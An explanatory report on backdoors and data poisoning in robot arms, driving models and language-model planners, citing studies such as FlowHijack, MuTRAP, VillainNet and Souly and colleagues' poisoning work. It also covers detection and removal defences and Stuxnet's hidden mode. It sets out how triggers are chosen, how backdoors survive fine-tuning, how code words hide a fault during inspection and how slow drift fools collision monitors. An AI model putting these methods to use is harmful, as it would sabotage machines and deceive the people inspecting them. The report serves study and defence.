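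Attackers could also poison training data through contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that language-model developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, and that researchers have studied this risk less than tampering with public web pages. A robot company that hires people to steer its arms to produce training data would face the same risk.

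An attacker can also poison a whole model and give it away. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who fine-tunes an open model on poisoned data and publishes the result as an improved version. The attacker controls every detail of the training, the people who download the model never see the data, and one upload could affect many robots.

### Two goals in one training run

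A poisoned training set contains normal demonstrations and a few triggered ones. In a triggered demonstration, the trigger is present and the attacker has replaced the correct movement with another. Training then pursues two goals at once:

minimise E_normal[ℓ(f(x; θ), a)] + λ · E_triggered[ℓ(f(x′; θ), a*)]

Here f is the network, x is a normal input and a is the correct movement for it. The input x′ contains the trigger, a* is the attacker's movement, ℓ measures the error, E is the average, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term keeps the error on normal demonstrations low, and the second trains the network to produce the attacker's movement when the trigger is present.

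An attacker who only supplies data gets the second term automatically, because ordinary training minimises the average error over all demonstrations. If a share α of them is poisoned, the second term has weight λ = α/(1 − α), which is about 0.01 when α is 1 per cent. An attacker who runs the training can choose a larger weight.

A toy controller with one movement shows why normal tests reveal nothing:

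a = w·x + v·t

Here x is the bowl's distance to the right in centimetres, and t is 1 if a blue cup is in view and 0 otherwise. Normal demonstrations contain no blue cup, so they determine w and have no effect on v. Suppose the normal demonstrations give w = 1 and the poisoned ones give v = −30. With the bowl 20 centimetres to the right, the hand moves 20 centimetres right. If somebody puts a blue cup on the table, the hand moves 10 centimetres left instead. A test without the cup multiplies v by zero, so the arm passes whatever the value of v. Acceptance tests measure the first term of the objective, which the attacker has deliberately kept low.

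### Making an arm fail

Guo and colleagues used the arm's starting posture as the trigger. A coloured object is an unreliable trigger because its appearance changes with the light, the angle and the background, whereas the joint sensors give much the same readings in any setting. The poisoned demonstrations started from a slightly unusual posture and reversed every correct movement. Random wrong movements worked less well and damaged normal performance, because they gave the network no consistent pattern to learn.

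The team poisoned 10 per cent of the training data for five models and tested them on five tasks with a real SO-101, a cheap six-jointed arm with 3D-printable parts. With the trigger, the arm failed its task in 90 to 98 per cent of trials. Without it, the poisoned models' success rate was on average only 1.6 percentage points lower than that of unpoisoned models. Somebody has to put the arm into the triggering posture, and Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician, whose job includes resetting the joints. A technician with that much access could sabotage the arm in simpler ways, such as loosening a bolt, but that would be easier to find afterwards.

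FlowHijack uses ordinary features of the scene as triggers, such as an upside-down cup or a person in the background wearing a watch. It targets π0, an openly available model that starts each movement as random numbers and refines them in small steps. The attack changes only the early steps, which settle roughly where the arm will go, and leaves the later ones to smooth the path. Its subtler version adds a small, constant error, so the hand moves smoothly at a normal speed but the gripper closes just beside the object.

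An and colleagues measured this on simulated robots, with 5 of the 50 demonstrations for each task poisoned. The subtler version made tasks fail in 64 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the trigger and the set of tasks. Average success on normal tasks fell from 94 to 93 per cent. An upright cup or one lying on its side had little effect, so the network had learned the cup's position as well as its presence. On a real Franka arm, a common research robot, the researchers report consistent failures but give no success rate. In one example, a white bag in the background made the gripper miss an ink bottle.

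The researchers also list an open drawer as a possible trigger. An owner would soon set that off by accident and report a fault, so an attacker has to choose a trigger that is common enough to look natural but too rare to appear in testing.

Both studies count an attack as successful when the arm fails its task, but arms often fail without an attack. In one of Guo and colleagues' simulations of long tasks, a poisoned model failed 46 per cent of the time with the trigger and 52 per cent without it, so the trigger appeared to have no effect. The results on the real SO-101 are much stronger, because the same models completed most of those tasks when the trigger was absent.

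### Making an arm do something else

Making an arm carry out a task of the attacker's choice is harder, because the arm has to approach the right object, grip it, carry it and let go in the right place. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack, called BackdoorVLA. The trigger combined an object in view with the word "magic" in the instruction. The researchers poisoned 4 per cent of the demonstrations and replaced the movements with those of a completely different task.

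In trials on simulated robots, the attacker's task succeeded 75 per cent of the time with a model called OpenVLA, 52 per cent with SpatialVLA and 48 per cent with π0-fast, a relative of π0. Another table in the paper lists 43 per cent for π0-fast. Using only the trigger word worked better on average than combining it with the trigger object (67 per cent against 58), but it requires the attacker to get an odd word into someone's instruction to the robot.

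On a real Franka arm running π0-fast, the team trained two poisoned models. When the trigger was present, one put a piece of fried chicken in the bin and the other put it on a plate. The attacks succeeded in 50 per cent of trials on average, and the arm completed its normal task in 60 per cent. Simulation poorly predicted how other attacks would perform on the real arm. For example, an older attack that makes the gripper open worked 94 per cent of the time on the simulated π0-fast with a visual trigger, but only 20 per cent on the real arm.

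Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, reduced the poisoned share of the training demonstrations to 1 per cent, or 5 out of 500 on one set of simulated tasks. The arm carried out the attacker's task in 78 per cent of trials, averaged over four models and four sets of tasks, compared with 15.5 per cent for the best earlier method at the same share. The success rate on normal tasks fell by 3.8 percentage points.

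The five poisoned demonstrations came from five of the ten tasks, but the trigger worked on one model in 86.4 per cent of 500 trials spread over all ten. Even if every trial on the five poisoned tasks succeeded, the trigger must have worked in at least 182 of the 250 trials on the other five. An inspector therefore cannot assume a task is safe just because its recordings are clean.

The team also tested a real PiPER arm running π0.5, another relative of π0, trained on 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. When an extra blue cup was on the table, the arm put it on the white plate, as the attacker wanted, in 46 of 80 trials (57.5 per cent), and failed its proper task in 72. Without the cup, it succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for an unpoisoned model. Chance typically changes such a comparison by about 8 percentage points, so nobody could identify the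 poisoned model from a difference of 2.5. Detecting such a difference reliably would take roughly 6,000 trials of each model, and a buyer would have no unpoisoned model for comparison.

The table gives averages over the models and tasks in each study. The FlowHijack figures are for the subtler version and the unobtrusive triggers.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Successful if the arm | Success, simulated | Success, real arm | Normal tasks completed, simulated | Normal tasks completed, real arm |
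|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorVLA | 4% | does the attacker's task | 58% | 50% | 75% after poisoning | 60% after poisoning |
| State Backdoor | 10% | fails its own task | 82% | 94% | 82% before and after | 91% before, 89% after |
| FlowHijack | 10% | fails its own task | 86% | no figure | 94% before, 93% after | no figure |
| Huang and colleagues | 1% | does the attacker's task | 78% | 57.5% | 91% before, 87% after | 62.5% before, 60% after |

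The 1 per cent figure is a better guide to the danger of downloaded models than to the danger of contractors adding a few bad recordings to a shared dataset, because Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the fine-tuning. Their method designs the trigger object to suit the model and trains the normal and the poisoned behaviour in separate sets of parameters, which it merges at the end. With an ordinary trigger object and the rest of the method unchanged, the attack's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 86 to 20 per cent. The two earlier methods, which mix the poisoned demonstrations into normal training, reached 8 and 15 per cent on the same tasks.

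### Does a larger dataset dilute the poison?

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that a few hundred poisoned documents were no less effective against language models in a larger collection of training text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and a successful attack made the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. With 250 poisoned documents the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough at any size.

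The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned chat models to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

None of the four robot studies shows whether the number of poisoned demonstrations matters or their share of the dataset, because the datasets have a fixed size and the two rise together. Li and colleagues tried poisoning 2, 4 and 10 per cent of the data on OpenVLA and got average success rates of 61, 75 and 76 per cent, which fits either explanation. A proper test would keep the poisoned demonstrations at, say, five while increasing the clean ones from 500 to 50,000.

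Such a test could go either way. Huang and colleagues found that in ordinary mixed training, clean and poisoned demonstrations pulled the shared parameters in conflicting directions 68 per cent of the time, so more clean data might well weaken the effect of the poison. But each demonstration contains many examples. Ten seconds at 20 commands a second gives 200 pairs of picture and movement, so five such recordings give 1,000. If the language-model result also holds for robot arms, five bad recordings would be as dangerous in a shared collection of a million as in one of 500.

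### Mis-training after delivery

The arms in these experiments stop learning once training ends, but other machines keep learning in use. The Defense Science Board warned in 2016 that an adversary could mis-train such machines just by exposing them to misleading experiences.

Suppose a factory arm has a collision monitor that learns the usual load on its motors, so that it can allow for wear. After each reading x, it moves its baseline b by 10 per cent of the deviation, and it raises an alarm if the deviation is more than 5 units:

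b_new = b + 0.1 × (x − b)

An attacker who can influence the load, or the sensor that measures it, keeps every reading just under 5 units above the current baseline. No alarm sounds, and the baseline rises by almost 0.5 units a step, or almost 50 units in 100 steps. If the normal load was 20 units, the baseline is now about 70, so a collision that raises the load to 74 sets off no alarm.

A slow drift in spoofed satellite signals gets past a drone's alarm by the same arithmetic, but it shifts the drone's estimated position. Mis-training a robot arm's monitor shifts the baseline it uses for normal readings, and that change can outlast the attack. If the monitor learns from every reading, 22 ordinary readings bring the baseline back to within 5 units of the true load. Designers often make a monitor ignore readings that raise an alarm, so that one broken sensor cannot corrupt the baseline. Such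 a monitor would reject the true load of 20 as abnormal and keep its baseline at 70. It would also give constant false alarms, and the owner might switch it off.

The calculation assumes the attacker controls every reading. If every second reading is genuine, the baseline settles about 5 units from the true value, because the genuine readings pull it back harder the further it moves.

Early research on gradual poisoning reached similar conclusions. In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Benjamin Rubinstein, Blaine Nelson and colleagues studied a program that learned the normal traffic of a large computer network. An attacker who added a little more false traffic before each retraining could teach the program to overlook a later attack. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov calculated that such poisoning works well when the attacker controls all the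 data, but that its effect has a strict upper limit when the attacker controls only part of it.

Attackers have tried this on systems in service. Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts in a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter by marking spam as legitimate mail. But a mail filter does not control a physical machine, and the two early studies used network traffic. In the robot experiments above, researchers used their own robot arms and poisoned the training before the arms were put to use, so the results provide no direct evidence about gradual mis-training of a delivered machine.

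### Checking the data

A provenance record lists who made each demonstration, when and on which robot, and a digital signature can show that nobody has changed it since. Neither proves that the demonstration is honest, because a bribed contractor can sign a poisoned one. The record is more useful once someone discovers the poisoning, because the owner can then find everything else from the same source and retrain without it. Guo and colleagues suggest that their attack could also help trace data. A dataset's owner could plant a harmless response to a secret posture and later test whether somebody else's model had learned from the data. In their tests, the correct posture ranked first among the candidates 97 per cent of the time.

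Filtering the demonstrations looks promising for small datasets, because anyone watching can see the poison in these attacks. The instruction mentions a bowl but the arm picks up a cup, or the arm fails its task. At 30 seconds each, a person could watch 500 demonstrations in just over four hours. A million would take more than 8,000 hours, so a large collection needs either software or sampling. Sampling can easily miss rare poison. If 5 of 500 demonstrations are bad, a random check of 50 has only a 41 per cent chance of including any of them. The four robot studies tested defences on the model or its inputs, but none screened the demonstrations this way.

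The input defences did badly. Li and colleagues found that adding noise to the camera picture made no difference to BackdoorVLA. Putting a protective sentence before each instruction stopped every attack but also stopped the arm from completing any normal task. An and colleagues tried rejecting movements that ended more than 10 centimetres from the target. This cut the success rate of FlowHijack's cruder version, which drives the arm to a fixed posture, from 100 to 18 per cent. The subtler version still succeeded 82 per cent of the time because it makes the gripper miss the target only narrowly.

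### Retraining or freezing the model

Retraining a suspect model on trusted data weakens a backdoor but often does not remove it. After 10,000 steps of clean retraining, FlowHijack's success rate fell from 100 to 68 per cent on one set of simulated tasks and from 73 to 56 per cent on another. The success rate of the attack by Huang and colleagues fell from 86 to 73 per cent after 5,000 steps, but part of that drop probably reflects a general decline in the arm's performance, because its success rate on normal tasks also fell by 5 percentage points.

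The toy controller shows why. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. Clean data has no blue cup, so t is zero and v has no effect on the error. Retraining therefore leaves v at −30, however long it runs. Real networks do not separate normal and backdoor behaviour so completely, which is why retraining weakens the backdoor at all. *ATAAT* (2026) similarly argues that clean training in real models mostly changes the neurons that the new task uses, so a backdoor stored in otherwise inactive neurons stays largely intact.

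Retraining a model on clean data offers reasonable protection against a careless attacker but little against one who expects it. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of a model change when users fine-tune it. The parts that process pictures and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce movements, so the team planted its backdoor in the parts that hardly change. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still had a success rate of 95 per cent on simulated tasks with OpenVLA and 80 per cent on a real Franka arm. The same fine-tuning reduced an older attack's success rates to 32 and 37 per cent respectively. These rates are calculated by comparison with an unpoisoned model, so they don't count its ordinary failures as successful attacks.

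Freezing the parameters before delivery prevents gradual mis-training because the machine no longer learns, but it also means the machine cannot adapt to wear, a new tool or a changed workplace. A compromise is to let it adapt only within a fixed distance of its original settings. If the collision monitor's baseline may move at most 15 units from its delivered value, the attacker cannot shift it any further after 30 steps.

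But freezing also preserves whatever the model has already learned. Developers often freeze a downloaded model's picture and language parts during fine-tuning to save computing power, and Zhou and colleagues hid their backdoor in those parts. Training a model from scratch on trusted data would avoid the problem, but most users download one because they cannot afford to train their own. They must either trust the publisher or search the finished model for triggers.

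## Hidden triggers in driving and robot-planning models

A buyer who searches a finished model for a backdoor first has to decide what the trigger might look like. In the early attacks it was visible. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a mark about the size of a Post-it note appeared at the bottom. They tried a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and of a flower. Software can search for small patches like these, and somebody might notice one on a real sign. Some newer triggers, such as the way a car has configured its own software or the moves a robot has just made, never appear in a picture.

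### A backdoor in one configuration of a driving model

A car's sign recogniser has to balance accuracy against speed. In a storm, the car drives slowly and visibility is poor, so a large, slow network works best. On a clear road at high speed, the car has to recognise signs sooner. A *SuperNet* handles both situations with a single neural network whose parts the software can switch on or off while the car is moving. Each combination of active parts is a *subnetwork*. The subnetworks share one set of parameters, so the car does not have to store or load a separate model for each situation.

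The common Once-for-All design can run as about 2 × 10¹⁹ different networks. It has five blocks, each of which can run with two, three or four layers. Each layer has three possible widths and three possible filter sizes, which gives nine versions. One block therefore has 9² + 9³ + 9⁴ = 7,371 versions, and the whole network has 7,371⁵.

In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) confined a backdoor to one chosen subnetwork and a few similar ones. This was difficult because the subnetworks share parameters. When the team poisoned a SuperNet in the ordinary way, virtually every subnetwork acquired the backdoor, so a buyer could have found it by testing almost any of them. Training only the target subnetwork on the poisoned pictures did not help much, because it still changed the shared parameters.

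VillainNet therefore trains the other subnetworks to ignore the trigger. Using pictures that contain the trigger, it minimises

δ(s, target) · L(s, correct answer) + p · L(target, attacker's answer)

Here s is a randomly chosen subnetwork, L measures the error, p is a weight, and δ is the distance between s and the target, from 0 for identical subnetworks to 1 for the most different. The first term trains the other subnetworks to give the correct answer, with the most weight on those least like the target, and the second trains the target to give the attacker's answer. The attacker can choose a distance measure that spreads the backdoor over all subnetworks of similar size, such as those a car might use in a storm, or one that limits it to very few.

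The attacker must be able to tamper with the training, perhaps as an insider or by publishing a poisoned SuperNet for others to download. Training a SuperNet can take more than a thousand hours of processor time, so organisations often share them. The attacker must also know how the car selects its subnetworks. The attack works only when the car is using the right subnetwork and a coloured square appears in the picture.

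The attack succeeded on 75 to 99.6 per cent of traffic-sign pictures, depending on the target subnetwork. When the square was in the picture but a different subnetwork was active, the rate was below 7 per cent in all but one comparison. An unpoisoned network gave the answer the attacker wanted about 3 per cent of the time.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* gives a success rate of 99 per cent once the backdoor is active, but does not mention the coloured square. The figure is near the top of the measured range and counts misclassified pictures. Oygenblik and colleagues tested image classifiers on a computer and never attacked a car. The announcement also says that attackers would gain control of the vehicle and could threaten to crash a taxi with its passengers inside. A misread sign can cause an accident, but it does not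 give an attacker control of the steering.

### What the 66-fold cost of checking means

The announcement also says that checking for the backdoor would take 66 times as much computing. To get this figure, Oygenblik and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in a sign recogniser, one at a time, and drew 1,000 random subnetworks for each. They counted a subnetwork as detectable if the attack's success rate in it was more than two standard deviations above the average for an unpoisoned model. Between 4 and 67 of each 1,000 were detectable.

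If k subnetworks in 1,000 are detectable, a tester who picks subnetworks at random needs 1,000/k tries on average to find a detectable one. Across the 12 backdoors, this average ranges from 15 to 250 tries, with a mean of 66. The two best-hidden backdoors account for more than half of the total, and a typical one takes about 30 tries. For a 95 per cent chance of success, a tester would need about three times the average number of tries, or roughly 200 when the average is 66.

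The real effort could be much greater, because the team already knew the trigger, while a buyer would have to search for an unknown one in every subnetwork. That search would probably miss the weak effects in some of the subnetworks that counted as "detectable". After one attack on the largest subnetwork, 66 of the 1,000 subnetworks counted as detectable, but the attack succeeded no more than 8.5 per cent of the time in any of them.

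The search could also take much less work than David Oygenblik suggests in the announcement, where he compares it to finding a needle among 10 quintillion straws. A carmaker has no reason to use any subnetworks except those that give the best accuracy for their speed, which might be a few dozen, and the attacker has to target one that the car will use. A buyer who gets a list of these subnetworks from the maker can test each one and block all the others.

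### Trigger words in a robot's planner

Some robots use a language model to plan their work. If the owner asks for coffee, the model returns a list of steps, such as walking to the kitchen and finding a cup, which conventional software carries out. One large model on a central server can serve many robots. To adapt it to a particular job, engineers often leave the model unchanged and train a *soft prompt*, a small set of numbers that goes in front of every request. These numbers guide the model as a written instruction would, but people can't read them.

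*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) hides a backdoor in this add-on. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies its training data, with the same two goals used to create a backdoor in a robot arm. The central model stays clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the backdoor.

The triggers were made-up words such as "herical", which a search program chose because training could link them reliably to a harmful plan. The team at Binghamton University tested seven openly available language models with two trigger words each. With a trigger in the request, the plans contained between 97.3 and 100 per cent of the harmful steps, compared with almost none without a trigger. The measure gives partial credit, so if the harmful plan is to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand, a plan that stops after grabbing the knife scores two-thirds.

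Poisoning did not noticeably reduce overall performance on ordinary tasks. In a household simulator, planners based on the model Llama 2 completed 69 per cent of six everyday tasks before poisoning and 71 per cent afterwards. Results for individual tasks changed much more. Success at working on a computer fell from 97 to 62 per cent, while success at watching television rose from 5 to 51 per cent. But a buyer would again have no unpoisoned planner to compare with.

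The physical demonstration used a robot arm on a wheeled base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand on a table. Told to "serve apple herical", the robot put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the hand instead of the apple. The team did not measure a success rate for this, and the percentages above are for written plans. The experiments covered only household tasks and models of up to about 8 billion parameters. An attacker can more easily get the trigger word into a request if the robot takes typed orders over a network than if its owner speaks to it in person.

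### Triggers in the robot's own condition

An owner who filters strange words out of requests and checks camera images for odd objects would still miss a trigger that comes from the robot's own body, such as the starting posture that set off a backdoor in robot arms.

In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) used the feel of the ground as the trigger. They simulated a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized, four-legged robot, in a room with a green sphere as its goal and a blue cylinder standing in for a person. A vision-language model chose where the robot should walk next, using a map, a list of detected objects and the pressure on each foot. The attacker poisoned this model's training examples and put a patch of small stones or low spikes on the floor. After the robot crossed the patch, the model was meant to send it towards the cylinder.

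A robot's feet also register odd pressures when it stumbles or bumps into a wall, so the researchers included such events in the training data and paired them with normal behaviour. On recorded test cases, the planner switched to the attacker's target after 76 per cent of real crossings. It behaved normally in 99 per cent of cases with no unusual contact and in 92.5 per cent of cases with a harmless bump.

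That last figure is a problem for the attacker. If each of the remaining 7.5 per cent set off the attack, a robot that had ten such bumps would have a 54 per cent chance of attacking somebody by accident at least once, and its owner would soon return it. The test checked only the planner's choices, so it does not show how often a walking robot would reach the person.

A trigger can also be a sequence of the robot's own past actions. Zhang and colleagues describe recent work in which a robot's earlier commands activate a hidden instruction, even if the room and the latest request are both normal. A robot with ten possible commands can produce a million sequences of six, and a tester who tries commands one at a time would never complete the right one. An attacker who can give the robot ordinary jobs might be able to produce the sequence without touching the robot.

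Investigators can reproduce the faults that most triggers cause. If a robot arm misbehaves in a certain posture, for example, a technician can return it to that posture and see the fault again. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, added a second signal to prevent this. In one version, the arm misbehaved only if it was in the trigger posture and its instruction ended with a particular code word. A different code word restored normal behaviour in the same posture. An attacker who could add words to the robot's instructions could therefore hide the fault during an inspection.

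The two versions with an off switch succeeded in 63 to 71 per cent of tests. When the second code word was present, the attack never occurred, and the commanded movements matched normal ones in 86 to 95 per cent of cases. The design reduced the detection rate of Isolation Forest, a program that looks for unusual movements, from 96–98 per cent to 1–18 per cent. Two other detectors still caught the attack, but they work only after somebody has set it off. One repeats the same input to see whether the odd response returns, and the other compares the overall pattern of movements with the normal pattern.

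These results come from recorded camera frames, with a fifth of the demonstrations poisoned. The researchers also gave the model false joint readings at every step, regardless of the arm's real posture. An attacker would need a way to do the same on a working robot.

### Why random testing fails

If a trigger appears in a share p of random tests, the chance of missing it in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

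A trigger that occurs once in a billion tests escapes a million of them with a probability of e^(−0.001), or 99.9 per cent.

| How often the trigger occurs | Missed after 1,000 tests | Missed after 1 million tests | Missed after 1 billion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tests | 37% | almost never | almost never |
| Once in a million tests | 99.9% | 37% | almost never |
| Once in a billion tests | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |

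A buyer would need 3 billion tests to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the rarest of these triggers, which would take 95 years at one test a second. The formula also works only if the trigger turns up in ordinary use at some fixed rate. Nobody says "herical" by chance, so a million recorded household requests would be no more likely to contain it than a thousand would.

Tests aimed at a likely kind of trigger can do much better. Each MuTRAP trigger word consists of two tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. A model with 128,000 tokens has about 16 billion such pairs, too many to try. But the tester may not need the exact word, because backdoors tend to respond to similar inputs too. When Al Nahian and colleagues put ten triggers into one planner, other words set off the attack up to 2.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a tester who added random nonsense words to harmless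 requests would see a harmful plan after about 40 tries on average. When the triggers were chosen by hand instead of by the search program, the rate was up to 72 per cent, so the first or second nonsense word would probably reveal the backdoor.

An attacker who expects this test can train the model to behave normally on near misses, as StepTrigger did with bumps. The buyer also has to guess which input channel carries the trigger, because testing with nonsense words would not reveal one that the robot senses through its feet.

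### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that some backdoors would be undetectable by any practical test. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, has one result for buyers who can only use a model and another for buyers who can also inspect its parameters.

For the first kind of buyer, the attacker uses a digital signature, the tool Galileo uses to authenticate its messages. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer; otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to find an input on which the two models differ. This method works for any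 model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does.

A buyer who can look inside the model might notice the signature checker. The second result rules out detection even by such a buyer, but for much simpler networks, in which the first layer's parameters are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the "random" parameters from a distribution with a secret pattern. Even with every parameter and all the training data, the buyer could not detect the pattern without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks, assuming that the seller scrambles the network before delivery, as a firm might do to protect trade secrets.

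The theorems show that undetectable backdoors are possible, a good reason to distrust any certificate based only on testing a finished model. They do not show that anybody has planted one, or that VillainNet and MuTRAP are undetectable. A signature must also arrive intact, because a single wrong bit makes it invalid. A typed command or network message can carry one reliably, but a camera viewing a road sign through rain would probably introduce errors, so this kind of backdoor suits a robot's planner better than a car's sign recogniser. Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable, or a separate monitor may override the dangerous movement whatever caused it.

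### Searching the model for a trigger

The detection tools in use are designed to find less perfect backdoors. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, calculates the smallest patch that would make an image classifier give a particular answer for almost any picture, and repeats this for every possible answer. For most answers the patch must be large. If a tiny patch is enough to make the classifier label every picture a speed-limit sign, somebody has probably planted a backdoor. The method needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it assumes that the trigger is a patch and that the buyer is testing the right subnetwork.

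Similar scanners exist for language models. Al Nahian and colleagues describe one that looks for unusually strong links between particular words and a fixed output, and another that extracts traces of poisoned training examples from the model and uses them to rebuild the trigger. They argue that spreading a backdoor over many trigger words would weaken both methods, which is plausible, but they did not run either scanner on their own planners.

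### Checking the plan instead of the model

Because a planner writes out its steps before the robot moves, a second program can check them without any information about triggers. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with MuTRAP, uses another language model for this check.

Harm can be hard to see in a long plan. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several harmless chores, and later serve coffee in the same cup. PROTEA therefore removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room and checks the plan one step at a time. After each step the judge accepts, a second call to a language model updates a record of where each object is and what it contains. If the judge finds a harmful step, the robot stops and makes a new plan.

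To test this, the team inserted harmful behaviour, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave, into household plans from a simulator. They compared the step-by-step method with showing the judge the whole plan at once.

| Judge | Harmful plans missed, whole plan | Harmful plans missed, step by step | False alarms among all alarms, whole plan | False alarms among all alarms, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
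| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 14.4% | 3.7% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 31.1% |

The more elaborate, step-by-step method was worse for these three judges. It caught hardly any more harmful plans, and with Grok-3-mini it raised about six times as many false alarms. When assessing single steps, the judges flagged a robot for walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. Three other judges missed between 21 and 49 per cent of harmful plans when they assessed whole plans, and the step-by-step method helped them substantially. The best method therefore depends on the judge, and a buyer would have to measure which works better.

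False alarms would matter more in a home than in this test. A household robot makes thousands of harmless plans for every poisoned one, if it makes any poisoned ones at all, so nearly all its alarms would be false. A 20-step plan also takes about 40 calls to a language model.

Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful steps themselves and did not test PROTEA on a planner with a backdoor. PROTEA would probably catch an order to cut a hand, which is obvious in the plan. All the judges were worst at detecting the loss of important things, such as keys or a phone thrown in the bin. The method also requires a judge without a backdoor, and it cannot check vision-language-action models or sign recognisers, because they produce no plan to read.

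### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner could also try to remove any backdoor without first checking whether there is one. BadNets reported that some neurons in its poisoned networks became active only when the trigger was in the picture. In 2018 Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg based a defence on this observation. They ran clean pictures through a network, deleted the neurons that stayed inactive and retrained the rest on clean data. In some cases this reduced the attack's success rate to zero while lowering normal accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. But an attacker who expects this defence can put the backdoor in neurons that the network also needs for clean pictures. Later attacks on robot arms used a similar approach, hiding the backdoor in parts of the model that retraining hardly changes.

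A newer method comes with a proof and works even on undetectable backdoors. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan never give the suspect model the real input. The simplest case is a model whose correct answers follow a linear rule, so that for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To get the answer for x, the owner picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If the numbers wrap round, as on a clock face, x + r is as random as r, so any trigger in x disappears. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 2 per cent of the time. Taking the majority answer from five separate attempts reduces that to less than 0.01 per cent. The owner needs no access to the model's parameters and never learns whether it had a backdoor.

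The proof covers only tasks whose correct answers follow certain mathematical rules, such as linear or polynomial ones. Reading road signs is not such a task. Adding a random picture to a photograph of a stop sign produces a picture with no correct answer, and nobody knows a formula for recovering the sign's meaning from it.

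## Hidden modes in ordinary control code

Researchers planted the backdoors described so far in their own models, usually in a laboratory. Machines in everyday service have also had hidden modes, written as ordinary control code without machine learning. One attacked uranium centrifuges in Iran, and another let about 11 million diesel cars pollute more on the road than in tests. Security researchers say hidden locks immobilised passenger trains in Poland, though the manufacturer denies installing them.

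A hidden mode takes little code. A controller already reads its sensors many times a second, so a programmer only has to add a rule that switches to different settings when certain readings occur together. The harder task is choosing a condition that is met whenever the mode should act but never during an inspection.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin-walled rotor. At Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers ran the machinery. They set the rotors' speed through frequency converter drives, which change the frequency of a motor's power supply. A higher frequency makes the motor turn faster.

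Stuxnet was a malicious program that spread among Windows computers, including those that engineers used to program such controllers. In its *Stuxnet dossier*, the security company Symantec says the program's final goal was to change the controllers' code and hide the changes from the operators. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted to it.

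Stuxnet did no physical damage on nearly all the computers it reached, because only a particular arrangement of equipment triggered it. Symantec's *Stuxnet breakthrough* lists a certain model of controller and communications module, connected to specific makers' drives running at 807 to 1,210 hertz. Schneier's *Stuxnet News* (2010) names the makers as Fararo Paya of Iran and Vacon of Finland. Few industrial motors run that fast, and the United States controls exports of drives that exceed 600 hertz because enrichment plants can use them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet worm targets automated systems for frequency converters* adds that the drives had to run at those frequencies for some time before Stuxnet acted. An engineer testing an infected controller on a bench with ordinary motors would have noticed nothing wrong.

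Once triggered, Stuxnet changed the drives' frequency for short intervals over a period of months. The stress in the wall of a thin spinning rotor is

σ = ρv²

where ρ is the density of the wall and v is its speed. A rotor that turns 30 per cent too fast therefore has to withstand 1.3² = 1.69 times the usual stress. Rotors also have critical speeds at which they vibrate strongly. Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* quotes Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control systems, who explains that this attack tried to over-speed the rotors and take them through such speeds. Because the changes were brief and occasional, their effects were hard to tell from ordinary mechanical trouble.

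By most accounts, the operators' screens at Natanz displayed recorded normal readings while the controller carried out the attack. The false readings misled the staff, whereas spoofing a drone's sensors misleads its controller.

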